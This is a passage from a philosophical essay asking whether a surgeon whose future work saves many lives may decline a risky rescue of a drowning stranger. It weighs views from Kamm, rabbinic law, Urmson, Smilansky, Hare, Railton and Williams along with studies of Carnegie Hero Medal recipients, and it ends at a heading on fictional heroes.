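Pummer raises a separate problem for limited addition. Suppose we can relieve one person's intense pain, many people's moderate pain or a great many people's mild pain. Moderate pain may be similar enough to each of the others for numbers to count, while intense and mild pain are too different. The many in moderate pain then take priority over the one in intense pain, and the great many in mild pain take priority over them, but the one in intense pain takes priority over those in mild pain. Every choice therefore looks wrong. Defenders can say that the priorities change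 when all three options are available, but they would have to say the same about large, medium and small risks of death.

### Whether the surgeon's patients have claims of their own

Frances Kamm accepts that numbers can matter but thinks some benefits should play no part in choosing whom to save. Suppose we can save either of two strangers, and saving the second would also let us cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat is irrelevant, because it would be unfair to take away the first stranger's equal chance of life for so small a benefit. That principle doesn't rule out counting the surgeon's patients, whose lives are at stake.

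Another argument associated with Kamm does apply to them. If five people each need a dose of our medicine, giving it to them helps them directly. If we give the medicine to a sick doctor, who recovers and saves five others, those five needed the doctor, and our medicine helped them only indirectly. Someone who died because we preferred the doctor could complain that we cared less about saving him because he was no use to other people. He couldn't make that complaint if we had given the medicine to five people who were as ill as he was.

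The obvious reply is that the doctor's patients are people too, with as much to lose as the man who isn't useful. Leaving them out of the count may show respect for him, but they will die as a result. Anyone who defends counting every life equally therefore has to show that the patients' claims are weaker because they are distant in time or because help reaches them indirectly.

Distance in time doesn't seem to make a life count for less. Suppose a rescue crew has fuel for only one trip. The crew is certain that one person will drown today unless it goes now, and that three others will drown tomorrow unless it waits. The crew should wait. A real crew would be less certain about tomorrow, and another boat might arrive by then, but V already accounts for both possibilities. It also doesn't matter that nobody can name the surgeon's future patients, since the crew should wait even if it doesn't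 know the three people's names.

Counting every life equally is harder to defend when saving one person would indirectly save others. Imagine that a lifeboat can reach either the clerk or a nurse who is carrying the only insulin for ten people on an island. Tossing a coin would seem callous towards the ten, although none of them needs the boat. A defender could say that the crew would be going for the insulin, and that if they could pick it up separately, they should give the nurse and the clerk equal chances. But the surgeon's patients need her skill, which nobody can pick up separately, and it is hard to see why that should make them matter less.

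A better argument for ignoring indirect benefits is that a public service that counted them would give some people less protection for the rest of their lives. If lifeboats go to the fuller ferry, no particular kind of person does worse, because anyone might be on either one. But if they go to whoever has the higher V, the clerk loses to the surgeon, and he will lose again whenever he needs a transplant or a place in intensive care that someone more useful also needs. Many old and severely disabled people would also keep losing.

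Defenders of the future-benefit view can answer that the clerk is a possible patient too. This answer is strong if the agent would save a thousand people who would otherwise die, but weak if she would save only one or two more than the clerk would.

### From drowning the stranger to staying on the bank

If either the surgeon or the stranger must die and their lives count equally, equality alone doesn't forbid her to drown the stranger. The constraint against killing does, and her patients can't override it because the equal-weight view gives her life no extra weight for them. The view is most secure in this case, because Ambrose, Rava and Coleridge all reached the same verdict and none of them made an exception for useful people.

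The prohibition is most open to doubt when both people will otherwise die. Rabbi Efrayim haKohen of Vilna thought that a person told "kill him, or I will kill you both" may obey to save himself, because refusing would not save the other man. Rabbi Hayyim Sofer limited this permission to threats made by human beings. When the danger was natural, as in a difficult birth, he forbade killing one person even to save the other. His rule forbids the surgeon to push the stranger under even if both would otherwise drown. Neither rabbi's reasoning depends on how useful the survivor would be, so each would give the clerk the same answer as the surgeon.

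The lifeboat case is less clear. Aish's *Saving Your Life over Another's* explains that the traveller may keep his water because he performs no act to kill his companion. It then asks whether a concentration camp prisoner could get himself taken off a list. If the guards would put someone else in his place, he would be doing more than the traveller who keeps his water, though he would not be killing anyone himself. The surgeon's request for a place that nobody yet holds is easier to defend. If every life counts equally, she may ask for the same chance as the stranger, but not for priority because of her patients. Kook's view might still let the crew give her priority.

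The equal-weight view gives much less support for a rescue when the surgeon is safe on the bank and the stranger is in the river. Staying there doesn't kill him, so the constraint doesn't apply. Kamm's distinction could count against a lifeboat crew that chose the surgeon over the clerk, but it doesn't count against her staying ashore, because she is now the scarce resource and her patients need her as directly as the stranger does.

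Equal weight also doesn't settle how much risk she should accept. If we left her future benefit out of the sum, her break-even risk would be 90%, the same as the clerk's. Rabbinic authorities ask people to accept much less risk. Walter Jacob describes a case considered by David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Egypt, in which a pasha threatens to kill one Jew unless another lets him amputate his leg. Ibn Zimra thought that giving up the leg was more than duty required. The Jerusalem Post's *Ask the Rabbi* reports that elsewhere he said a person should attempt a rescue if harm to the rescuer is unlikely. Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority in twentieth-century America, considered it permissible and meritorious to take a remote risk, provided the attempt was not suicidal.

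A 1% chance of drowning may or may not be remote enough to create a duty under Ibn Zimra's rule. Giving every life equal weight requires only that the answer be the same for the surgeon as for the clerk. If he must swim out, so must she, even though a thousand patients depend on her. That is difficult to defend to the patients, because they also need her to save them, and there are more of them.

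## Whether rescue is optional, and whether heroism can be a mistake

Counting lives equally means that the same answer applies to the surgeon and the clerk on the riverbank, but it doesn't settle whether they must attempt the rescue. Many people would say that both may stay where they are, because nobody has to risk death for a stranger. If so, the surgeon can refuse without citing her thousand patients, just as the clerk, who has none, can.

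### What nobody can demand

J. O. Urmson gave this view its best-known example in 1958. Soldiers are practising with live explosives when a grenade slips and rolls towards them, and one soldier throws himself on it to protect the others. According to Archer, Urmson denied that this was the soldier's duty because nobody could reasonably have demanded it of him and nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

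Some heroism is still a duty. Urmson also described a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city. He is a hero because most people in his place would have fled in fear, but he owes it to his patients to stay. A man who volunteers to give medical aid in such a city does more than his duty, and in Urmson's terms he is a saint, as Elizabeth Pybus explains in *Saints and Heroes*. The surgeon by the river is more like the volunteer, since the man in the water is not her patient.

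But Urmson's soldier faces almost certain death, while the surgeon faces a 1% risk. *A Puzzle about the Demands of Morality* contains a case that makes it less clear that she may refuse. A man has worked for forty years at a job he hates, saving almost everything for his retirement. His ship sinks, and he escapes in a lifeboat with all his savings in gold, jewels and cash. He sees someone drowning, but the boat cannot hold both the person and the savings. Most people asked about the case said that he must throw the savings overboard.

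A man who had to choose between losing forty years of savings and taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of death might well take the chance. If the size of a sacrifice decides whether we can demand it, and we can demand his savings, perhaps we can also demand that the clerk swim. People accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, which counts against the reply that risking one's life is different in kind from losing money. If that reply fails, the surgeon does have to appeal to her patients' need for her to justify staying ashore.

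Scheffler's prerogative lets a person refuse more than this, but only up to a point. The clerk needs a weighting factor of about 90 to be allowed to stay out of the river. With that factor he could refuse to die for 91 strangers, because his death would do only 90 lives' worth of good on balance, but he would have to die for 92. Vallentyne, in *On the Duty of Altruism*, discusses Steven Cahn's question of whether a person must give up her life if that is the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city. On Scheffler's account she must if the city is large enough, whatever the factor is. Anyone who thinks she may still refuse has to hold that some sacrifices are too great to demand, however many people would benefit.

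Some heroes say they had no choice. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape the Nazis while working for the Dutch resistance, said he had done his duty and nothing more. Archer and Ridge (2015), in *The Heroism Paradox*, discuss Daniel Inouye, an American lieutenant who kept directing his platoon in Italy after a grenade shattered his arm. He later spoke of his job, his obligation and his mission. Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay think heroes are probably better than onlookers at judging whether an act was a duty. Archer and Ridge think Inouye mistakenly believed he was obliged to act as he did because he identified so closely with his moral goals.

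This testimony is weak evidence that the surgeon has a duty to swim. Inouye was an officer in battle and Weidner had joined the resistance, so both had taken on dangerous tasks. Wesley Autrey is a better comparison, because he was a bystander who jumped onto a New York subway track to save a stranger from a train. He said he had done what he felt was right, which a person can say about an optional act. Archer and Ridge also observe that heroes don't usually judge other people harshly for doing less, though we might expect them to if they thought everyone had the same duty.

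### Costs over a lifetime

In an article for Oxford University Press, Pummer looks at what a person gives up over her whole life. He imagines that once an hour you can save another distant person from drowning by pressing a button, each time giving up a little time or money. Pressing it every hour for the rest of your life would be an enormous sacrifice, and Pummer doesn't think you have to make it. He thinks morality can require you to give up an hour, but not a decade, to save a life, and he finds it unclear where the line falls between them.

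Consider a surgeon who has already given up a great deal for others and retires tomorrow. The future-benefit view would have her accept almost the same risk as the clerk, but if total sacrifice over a lifetime is what matters, her past sacrifices could excuse her from some of that risk. Pummer is unsure how far such an excuse goes. He doubts that someone who does far more than her share in her twenties is permitted to spend the rest of her life drinking margaritas.

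*A Puzzle about the Demands of Morality* suggests that sacrifices already made may excuse very little. Its other main case is a surgeon who could keep one patient alive only by operating on him every working day for forty years, for almost no pay. He would give up about as much as the man in the lifeboat, yet it seems he may refuse. The paper's explanation is that his forty years of hardship lie ahead, while the other man's are already over. On this principle, the retiring surgeon's past sacrifices would do little to excuse her from a rescue, but her possible death would count for more because it is still to come.

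### Whether the surgeon may go

The arguments so far concern whether the surgeon may stay. Showing that she would be wrong to go takes a different kind of reason. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer distinguishes reasons that help to make an act required from reasons that help only to make it permissible. The surgeon's own danger is of the second kind, so it can excuse her from swimming but cannot oblige her to stay, though her patients' lives might. If rescue is optional only because it endangers the rescuer, it is hard to see why protecting her patients should be optional, since she can do that by staying safely on the bank.

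Scheffler's prerogative doesn't easily permit her to go, because if we count lives, the best outcome is that she stays ashore and lives, which seems to require no sacrifice from her. But she might suffer terrible guilt if she stayed. Archer cites a study by Samuel and Pearl Oliner in which many people who had helped Jews escape the Nazis said that they could not have forgiven themselves for doing otherwise. With a weighting factor of 90, guilt as bad for the surgeon as losing an eighth of a life would be enough to permit the swim.

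A simpler defence of swimming out is that she doesn't owe her patients the rest of her career. Suppose she may quit surgery tomorrow and open a bookshop, even though a thousand people will die without her. Then by swimming out she would risk only help that she was free to withhold, and it would be odd if those people could insist that she stay alive to provide it.

The surgeon may still owe some of her future work. Pummer considers a duty to spend roughly 10% of one's lifetime money and time on helping distant strangers. If she owed a tenth of her remaining career, that tenth would save 100 people, and a 1% risk of drowning would mean one expected death among them. Going would save an expected 0.9 lives, so even this modest duty would narrowly count against a 1% risk, though it would allow a risk of half a per cent. If she had already done her share, she could go at any risk she chose.

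Anyone who holds back for this reason will struggle to look admirable. A commenter on *Superhero Bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagined a policeman whose death in a rescue would lead to more deaths than the rescue prevented. The commenter wrote that the virtuous choice would look "downright cowardly".

### Smilansky's puzzle

Smilansky argues that a heroic rescue can be a mistake even if nobody's future depends on the rescuer. He considers people who give up their lives, or put them at great risk, to save one stranger when they have no duty to do so.

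Smilansky starts with sacrifices that he thinks are clearly mistaken. A person should not run into a burning house to save a hamster. And if three decent young people die saving a hateful, once violent bully, the people who died were worth much more than the person they saved. He thinks this would be true even if only one of them had died.

Smilansky thinks an ordinary rescue resembles the exchange with the bully, even though the rescuer and the stranger start out roughly equal in worth. In his view, the rescuer becomes a rare and admirable person by giving up her life for someone else. The world then loses a hero and keeps an ordinary man, and the exchange is worse the more admirable her sacrifice was.

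Smilansky describes a possible paradox. Sacrificing oneself for a stranger is morally wonderful, but for that reason it is arguably always a mistake, and an act that is always a mistake cannot be wonderful. He doesn't insist that such a sacrifice is a mistake in every case. A repentant mafioso who talks to the police, knowing that his former associates will probably kill him, has lost much of his worth through his crimes. His sacrifice may restore some of it, so Smilansky thinks it can be fitting for him to take the risk.

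Smilansky applies the same reasoning to people who have already been heroes. A woman who once risked her life to save a drowning child is still a hero a dozen years later, even if she has lived quietly since. If she now sees a second person drowning, arguably she should let them drown, because the world would lose a hero if she died trying to save them. By this reasoning, the braver people have been, the fewer risks they should take. Smilansky admits that this at first seems absurd.

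He supports these conclusions with what he calls the Test of Hope. Suppose we know that a rescuer drowned while saving one of five people, but not which of the five was saved. It might have been a man who lures rescuers to their deaths, an unrepentant mafioso, the bully, an ordinary person or a past hero. Smilansky thinks we would reasonably hope it was the past hero. In another version, we know that either the rescuer or the swimmer drowned, but not which. He thinks we would hope the rescuer survived, unless the swimmer was a past hero too, in which case he is ambivalent.

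The argument rests on moral worth, not on what the rescuer would do later. Smilansky notes that people mourn someone like Gandhi as a special loss even if he is very old and no longer doing great things. Smilansky raises the surgeon's argument only in a footnote, where he doubts how much more good heroes would do. That doubt does little to weaken her argument, because her V comes from her skill, not her willingness to die.

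### Worth that comes from the act

Smilansky assumes that most of the hero's special worth arises when she makes the sacrifice. This is a problem for his argument, because she would not have that worth if she had stayed on the bank.

Suppose an ordinary life is worth 1 and a hero's is worth 2. If an ordinary woman stays ashore and the stranger dies, her life remains, worth 1. If she dies saving him, his life remains, also worth 1. In the second case the world has lost a hero worth 2, and Smilansky compares that dead hero with a living one. But the woman would not have become a hero by staying ashore.

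A rescuer's life might become worth more because she attempts the rescue. Suppose her life and the stranger's are each worth 1 now, and hers would be worth 2 if she saved him and survived. If she is certain to save him and has an even chance of surviving, the expected worth of going is 2, which is 1 for his life plus half of 2 for hers. The expected worth of staying is 1. So when a rescuer may survive, the worth she would gain from the rescue is a reason to attempt it.

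Smilansky could reply that she was already admirable because she was ready to go, and that staying would preserve this worth. But he also says that someone who considers the sacrifice but doesn't make it is worth much less than someone who does. If so, staying would preserve much less worth.

The past hero differs because she has her special worth whether she goes or stays. If she is worth 2 and would certainly die, a second rescue would lose someone worth 2 to save someone worth 1. Smilansky's puzzle is therefore strongest for the past hero, the case he thought seemed absurd.

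Even so, by this reasoning she should hold back only when the danger is great. If she is certain to save the stranger, going is better whenever her risk of death is below 50%. This is the break-even formula with her extra moral worth in place of V. A 1% risk would be too high only if her past heroism made her worth more than 100 ordinary people, which is much harder to believe than that a surgeon might save a thousand patients.

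The Test of Hope has a related weakness. When we hope that the rescuer survived and the swimmer didn't, we are comparing two outcomes in which the rescuer went into the water. Our hope shows whom we would like to survive once the rescue has begun, not whether the rescuer should have begun it. To test that, we would have to compare an outcome in which she dies saving the stranger with one in which she stays on shore and the stranger drowns. It is much less clear which we would hope for.

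The version with five possible swimmers suggests that we care more about past heroes than about ordinary people. But our reason for hoping that a past hero was saved may be that she deserves some good luck, not that her life is worth more. Smilansky himself warns that hope doesn't settle what we may do. We might hope that a poor person wins the lottery instead of a billionaire, but that doesn't entitle us to fix the draw.

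If the surgeon went in and one of the two drowned, we would probably hope it was the stranger, for her patients' sake. Here that hope does bear on whether she should go in, because her patients already depend on her and staying out of the water would protect them.

### Equal worth and admiration

One could also reject Smilansky's first step by denying that heroism makes a person's life worth more. We can give the hero a medal and still think the clerk's death would be just as bad as the hero's. Smilansky answers that equal worth cannot explain why it is a mistake to die for the bully, who is as much a person as anyone else.

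Smilansky considers a compromise on which anyone who meets a basic standard of decency is worth dying for. The bully no longer meets that standard, and the hamster never did. He thinks this still ignores the extraordinary value of people who sacrifice themselves. But his critics deny that these people have extra value, and the compromise explains both of his examples without assuming it. He also doesn't want governments to give heroes vaccines first, though he thinks equal treatment can be good policy even when some deaths are a greater loss than others.

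This objection does not refute the surgeon's argument. She can accept that she, the stranger and each of her patients are worth the same, and still point out that there are a thousand patients and only one stranger.

Another reply to Smilansky is that heroic acts inspire other people to do good. He doubts that the effect is large, and adds that it would shrink if people came to see these acts as mistakes. This second point assumes what he is trying to prove. People today do admire heroes, so any good that their admiration for a rescuer leads to is a real result of her act. They might go on admiring her even if Smilansky persuaded them, since he says that a hero who makes a mistake is still a hero.

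That remark also weakens the last step of his paradox, that a mistaken act cannot be wonderful. Pummer has argued that an act can be wrong and yet praiseworthy overall. *Impermissible Altruism*, a reply to him, criticises Pummer's argument but proposes what its author considers a better candidate for such an act. If such acts exist, the surgeon's swim might be one, and we could admire her for it while wishing she had stayed ashore.

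Smilansky is more convincing when he doubts how much inspiration achieves. In expectation, the surgeon's swim would lose 10.01 lives and save 0.9, so it would have to inspire others to save more than nine people on average to make up the difference. He also finds it repellent that many small good deeds by other people could decide the matter in favour of a death. In his view, what seems to matter is the person in danger and the rescuer's own life. Taken strictly, that would also exclude the surgeon's patients, although they stand to lose their lives and not just some encouragement.

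### A parent on the bank

In his puzzle, Smilansky assumes that the rescuer's life is hers to give, which excludes, for example, a single parent of five young children. Like the surgeon, such a parent has a reason to stay alive because other people need her, but her reason doesn't depend on how many lives she would save.

A single mother on the bank faces the same 1% risk. If she drowned, relatives would bring up her children and all of them would survive, so her V is zero. Under the break-even formula, she should accept a risk of up to 90%, just like the clerk. Yet most people would think she has a much better reason than the clerk to stay ashore, because of what she owes her children. She would have that reason even if she had only one child and an aunt could bring the child up equally well.

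If the surgeon's own son were the one drowning, she would have to take risks for him that she need not take for a stranger. But if she goes by the number of lives, she should let him drown, because a 1% risk to her patients outweighs his life just as it outweighs a stranger's. Godwin would have had to agree, because he thought there was no "magic" in the pronoun "my" that justified favoring one's own family.

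A parent's duty doesn't rule out all danger, since parents are allowed to drive cars and join the fire service. The duty might forbid the mother from swimming out at a 1% risk, or it might only give her more freedom to refuse. *The Rules of Rescue* supports at least that freedom, because Pummer holds that our connections to particular people can strengthen our permission not to help strangers.

The surgeon may have similar duties to some of her patients. Vallentyne notes that promises and contracts can create special duties to make sacrifices, and presumably they can also create duties to stay alive. If the surgeon has promised to operate tomorrow on a woman whom nobody else can treat, she owes that woman something she doesn't yet owe to people who haven't fallen ill. Counting the woman as one extra life would lower the clerk's break-even risk only from 90% to 45%. So if the promise is enough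 to keep the surgeon out of the river at a risk of 1%, that is because she gave her word, not because of the number of lives at stake.

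## The case for a settled readiness to rescue

The surgeon's promise to her patient matters because she made it before she reached the river. On the settled-readiness view, most of what matters about a rescue also happens beforehand, while a person is forming her character. A good person may still check the current and look for a rope before going in, but she doesn't stop to calculate how much her own life is worth.

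People with a settled readiness to rescue will sometimes attempt a rescue that is expected to lead to more deaths than it prevents. Some defenders of the view accept this because they think people with this character do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate. Others accept it because they think there is something wrong with calculating at that moment, whatever the consequences.

### Habits that do more good than calculation

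The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended the first idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He held that we think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level we follow simple principles in daily life, such as not stealing, an example from the profile *Richard Hare*. At the critical level we choose which principles to live by and decide what to do when they conflict. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Moral Thinking*, Hare derived the rules of critical thinking from the logic of moral words and believed they led to utilitarianism, the view that we should do what is best for everyone in total. A being with superhuman powers could always think at the critical level, but a person who is cold and frightened will often do better by following a good principle.

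"Help people who are drowning" seems a good principle, but the surgeon has also learned not to abandon people who need her. When those principles conflict, Hare's theory has her move to the critical level of thinking, where she calculates which choice does more good and stays ashore. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argued that such conflicts are much more common than Hare supposed, so people have to think critically very often. Hare could reply that the surgeon should have ranked the two principles in advance. But anyone ranking them calmly in advance would also take the thousand patients into account.

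Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, reached a similar view by separating what makes an act right from how a person should decide. For Railton, the right act is the one that in fact does the most good. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living by that standard but doesn't apply it to every decision, because doing so can lead her to act worse. Railton's examples include a tightrope walker who must not stop to reflect on the value of concentrating, and a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise.

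Railton thought a person might be right to develop a habit of helping promptly in emergencies, even though it would almost certainly lead her to do some things she would have avoided if she had stopped to think, because without the habit she would act rightly even less often. He did not conclude that everything she does from a good habit is right. If the surgeon swims out and does more harm than good, she has acted wrongly, although she may have the character she ought to have.

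A footnote in Railton's paper makes this argument harder to apply to the surgeon. He says we have to compare the total gains and losses from a habit, not just count how often it leads to the right act. If the surgeon swims out at a 1% risk, the expected net loss is 9.11 lives. If the risk were one in 10,000, the same rescue would have an expected net gain of about 0.8 lives. Suppose stopping to think would make her too late in half of these safer emergencies. She would then need to meet about 23 of them for every swim at a 1% risk before the habit did more good than harm, and few people encounter that many emergencies of this kind.

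The need for speed is a reason to decide in advance, but she could also have decided in advance to stay out of the water. If she had resolved years ago never to enter fast water without a rope, she could follow that rule at once and start looking for a branch to hold out. Railton accepted that people can train themselves to respond to features of a situation, though he warned that such refinements have drawbacks.

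### One thought too many

Bernard Williams objected to the calculation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes his best-known example, in which a man can rescue only one of two people and chooses his wife. Williams said that she might hope he was moved simply by the thought that she was his wife. If he also thought "that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife", Williams said, he had one thought too many. For Williams, the man's reason comes from her place in his life and doesn't need a general rule to support it.

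The man in the river has no such place in the surgeon's life, so the example applies to him only if we extend it. He might hope that she sees a person drowning and is moved by that. If her next thought is that she is worth 1,001 of him, he could feel that she has failed to respond to him properly, even if she then decides to swim.

This objection also applies to Railton's rescuer, who doesn't calculate on the bank but keeps her habit of rescuing because it has good results. Williams argued that a person cannot regard her own moral dispositions merely as devices for producing good outcomes, because they are part of what gives her life meaning. He thought no one could coherently live by her dispositions while justifying them only by their results.

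Railton answered that a commitment can be sincere and still depend on something else. In his example, a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly learns to love the game for its own sake. The player's love of the game is real, even though he would have given up the attempt if his play had not improved. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argued that this kind of answer fails for friendship, because the problem is that the friendship is conditional, and not only what the friend is thinking about at the time. This objection seems less damaging in a rescue, because a friend may well mind that your friendship would end if it stopped doing enough good, while a drowning man wants your help and not your friendship.

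Defenders of the future-benefit view can also reply with the "subsumption" strategy described in *The Alienation Objection*, part of an online guide to utilitarianism. On this strategy, caring about the general good can consist of caring directly about particular people. The surgeon could then care about the man in the water for his own sake and about each of her patients for theirs. She would be counting people she cares about, like a parent who has to choose between one child and three.

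Williams's argument doesn't show that she should swim, either. He imagined a man called Jim who must kill one villager to prevent the killing of twenty, and he supposed that utilitarians were probably right about what Jim should do. He objected to the considerations they used to reach that answer. He also thought it absurd to ask people to set aside the projects their lives are about whenever a utilitarian calculation goes against them. If surgery is what this woman's life is about, his argument might protect her from having to risk it. She would then be staying because of what her work means to her, rather than because she gave her survival a weight of 1,001.

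### What a known refusal would cost

So far, the sums have assumed that the surgeon can stay on the bank and go on to save all 1,000 patients. But people may stop relying on her when they hear what she did. Suppose this reduces her future good by a fraction c, so that staying costs 1,000c lives. Going saves 0.9 lives and avoids that loss, at an expected cost of 10.01. Going is therefore better when

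0.9 + 1,000c > 10.01,

which means when c is above about 0.91%. That is about nine patients, or just under three months' work in a career of twenty-five years. If the hospital suspended her for three months while it looked into the incident, she would have done better to swim.

The threshold for c hardly changes for people who will do far more good than she will. If we ignored trust, someone who expects to save a million people would break even at a risk of death of less than one in a million. But a loss of trust would also lead to far more deaths in this person's case, so a 1% risk becomes worth taking once c reaches almost exactly 1%. In general, when V is very large, c has to be about as large as the risk of death to justify a rescue. At a 10% risk, a known refusal would have to destroy about a tenth of the person's future good.

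The surgeon might not lose even 0.91%. V includes only patients whom nobody else would save, and a dying woman is unlikely to refuse the one surgeon who can help her because that surgeon once stayed ashore. Some patients might trust the surgeon more, since she stayed ashore for their sake. She is more likely to lose the respect of the nurses, managers and donors she depends on. A campaigner who asks volunteers to go into danger would have more to fear, because her work depends on people believing that she would do the same for them.

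A remark reported in Neiman's *Victims and Heroes* (2010) gives some support to the idea that people value rescuers as a kind of insurance. When Neiman described her wonder at Wesley Autrey's subway rescue, the psychologist Steven Pinker insisted that her feeling was a wish that someone would do the same for her if she fell. Neiman disagreed, and argued that heroes show us that people are free to put justice above their own survival. Even if Pinker was right, we can't infer from his remark how people treat someone who refuses, or for how long, so c remains a guess.

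### How rescuers describe their decisions

If the surgeon gets used to asking what her life is worth before she helps anyone, she may also become slower to respond to the people in front of her, including her patients. The best evidence that rescuers don't usually ask this question comes from recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save someone they have no responsibility to protect.

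In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) took 51 statements about why medallists had acted from published interviews with them. They recruited 312 people online to rate how each decision was made, from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, the raters also read statements by other people about times when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well.

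| Statements | Average rating (1 = intuitive, 7 = reasoned) | Share containing words of restraint or inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie medallists | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| People describing intuition | 2.84 | 8% |
| People describing careful reasoning | 6.23 | 40% |

Forty-seven of the 51 medallists' statements had an average rating on the intuitive side of the scale. The last column comes from word-counting software, which Rand and Epstein used in case the raters had misunderstood the question.

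Rand and Epstein checked whether the medallists acted on instinct only because they had no time to think. They asked another 106 people to estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute, which is long enough for the surgeon to make her calculation. The medallists' statements from those cases were still far more intuitive than the accounts of careful reasoning.

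Some medallists did notice the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, saw a man stab a girl in a bakery and fought him. He remembered thinking that he had to get the man out of the door and that the man could kill him too. Kubitz was stabbed in the ribs. He didn't describe weighing the risk to himself against anything.

Rand said in an interview for the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Heroes act first and think later* that these heroes go with their gut and "avoid the pull of selfish rationalization". His study doesn't show that thinking would have stopped them. Everyone in it had attempted a rescue, so it left out people who thought about it and then left, and people who ran away on instinct. To find out whether a habit of not calculating leads to more rescues, we would need to compare all of these groups.

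The statements have other weaknesses, several of which Rand and Epstein point out. Journalists chose whom to interview and what to print. The medallists were remembering frightening events and may have been wrong about what went through their minds. People praised in public may also prefer to say they didn't think about it, because that sounds modest. Rescuers who died could not be interviewed. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt. If that was the risk the rescuers faced, and their chance of success was 90%, as at the river, then on the future-benefit view anyone with a V above about six should hold back. But the medal is for extraordinary risks, so most rescues are presumably much safer.

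Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, compared 347 people, including 27 Carnegie medallists, with 207 controls. The rescuers scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that includes not seeking gain at other people's expense, and were less prone to distress on their own account in an emergency. That fits the idea that people who help are not preoccupied with themselves. But the self-weighting surgeon isn't seeking gain at anyone's expense, and she could be calm on the bank. The researchers measured these traits only after the rescues, so they could not rule out that the rescues had changed the rescuers.

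Some evidence suggests that people can learn to be ready to rescue. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes Darryn Frost, who confronted the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. Growing up in South Africa, he had taught himself to override his fear when someone else was in need. He said the habit had sometimes got him into trouble, much as Railton would have predicted. If people can learn to override fear in this way, perhaps they can also train themselves to ignore a drowning man. None of these studies shows that refusing a single rescue for the sake of a thousand patients would have that effect.

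### Whether the excuse would spread

Other people might also copy the surgeon. If everyone hears that she was right to stay ashore because of the good she will do, a bystander who will do very little good may persuade himself that the same applies to him. Each time someone like the retired clerk stays out of the river for this reason, the expected loss is 0.89 lives. The surgeon's refusal would have to lead to eleven such mistakes before swimming would have been the better choice.

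But people might also copy her if she swam. If just one other surgeon with the same V followed her example and swam at a 1% risk, the expected loss would grow by another 9.11 lives. The worry about imitation favours swimming only if people are much more likely to copy her when they wrongly stay ashore than when they wrongly swim.

The evidence for either kind of copying is indirect. Rand and Epstein suggest that the medallists acted as they did because people turn whatever works in daily life into a habit, then apply it where it may not work. Helping friends and colleagues usually benefits the helper in the long run, so people come to help automatically, even when a stranger's life is at stake. They cite experiments in which playing repeated games for money, with either long or short runs, changed how people behaved in a later one-off game with an anonymous partner. This suggests that habits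 carry over from one setting to another, but the stakes were small, and the players were responding to their own experience, not someone else's example.

### Agreeing on an exemption in advance

If imitation is the problem, one solution is to let people stay ashore only when someone else has confirmed how much good they will do. We can test this policy by asking whether people would agree to it before knowing which role they would have.

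The answer depends on which roles are possible. Suppose two people know that one of them will be the surgeon and the other will be drowning, but don't know who will be which. If they cared only about themselves, both would want the surgeon to attempt the rescue, because the swim adds 90 percentage points to the drowning person's chance of survival and takes only one from hers. They would agree to exempt her only if they cared about the patients or might be among them. If the group included the thousand patients, everyone would want her to stay, as before, but only if she would save them.

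People who didn't know which role they would have would find it much harder to agree to exempt anyone who merely claims to be important. Suppose that one bystander in a thousand is like the surgeon and the rest are like the clerk. Each genuine exemption saves 9.11 expected lives and each false one loses 0.89, so the policy would do more harm than good if just over 1% of the clerks claimed the exemption. They would have good reason to fear this, since people easily overestimate their own importance when a rescue would put them at risk.

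A verified exemption would remove most of the drawbacks of refusing. If everyone knew in advance that certain surgeons were not expected to attempt dangerous rescues, a refusal would disappoint nobody, and a clerk could not use the same excuse. The surgeon wouldn't have to judge the value of her own life on the riverbank either, because other people would already have done it. She could still be the kind of person who helps without hesitation, by throwing ropes, calling for a boat and treating the man when he reaches the shore. Defenders of settled readiness can accept all this, although they would be conceding most of the future-benefit view. Without such an arrangement, people have only the surgeon's word that her future work justifies refusing.

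### A refusal that nobody sees

Suppose, finally, that the surgeon and the stranger are alone, so that if she walks away, no one will ever know, and she loses no trust and sets no example. To justify walking away on these grounds, she would have to be fairly sure that no one will find out. If a known refusal would reduce her future good by a fifth, a one-in-twenty chance of being found out is enough to make swimming better.

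If she really is sure, the arguments about trust and imitation give her no reason to swim. Some philosophers would object that a moral principle must be one we can state publicly, and "refuse when nobody is watching" doesn't look like one. Railton rejected that requirement because he thought it strange to insist on announcing a way of making decisions whatever the consequences. He therefore cannot object to her refusal simply because it is secret.

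Railton could say that the refusal is the right act but that a person with the best character would not refuse. His own example is Juan, who has a commuting marriage and makes an extra trip to see his wife when she is unhappy, knowing that the fare would do more good if he gave it to a charity to dig a well. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly, but that he might do less good in the end if he were the kind of man who would stay at home and write the cheque. Similarly, if the surgeon's friends and colleagues can tell that she would go in even when nobody was watching, they may trust her for it. She can't keep that character and also walk away whenever she is alone. Whether the character is worth having still depends on how much good it does her patients, and at a 1% risk they would need to gain more from it than they lose.

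Williams's objection applies even if nobody finds out how the agent thinks. If it is a failing to look at a drowning man and think about what one's own life is worth, it is still a failing when no one is watching. This makes his objection harder to evade than the arguments about trust, but it also means he cannot point to any lives that would be saved if the agent stopped thinking that way.

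## Fictional heroes who risk themselves for one person

Many heroes in popular fiction can do far more future good than the surgeon, because whole cities or planets depend on them. Most of them still risk their lives to save one person, and audiences love them for it. If the future-benefit view is right, some of these heroes are making terrible mistakes. Their stories can help show what people admire in a rescue, but they can't settle whether the heroes are wrong.

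### The Doctor and Wilfred Mott
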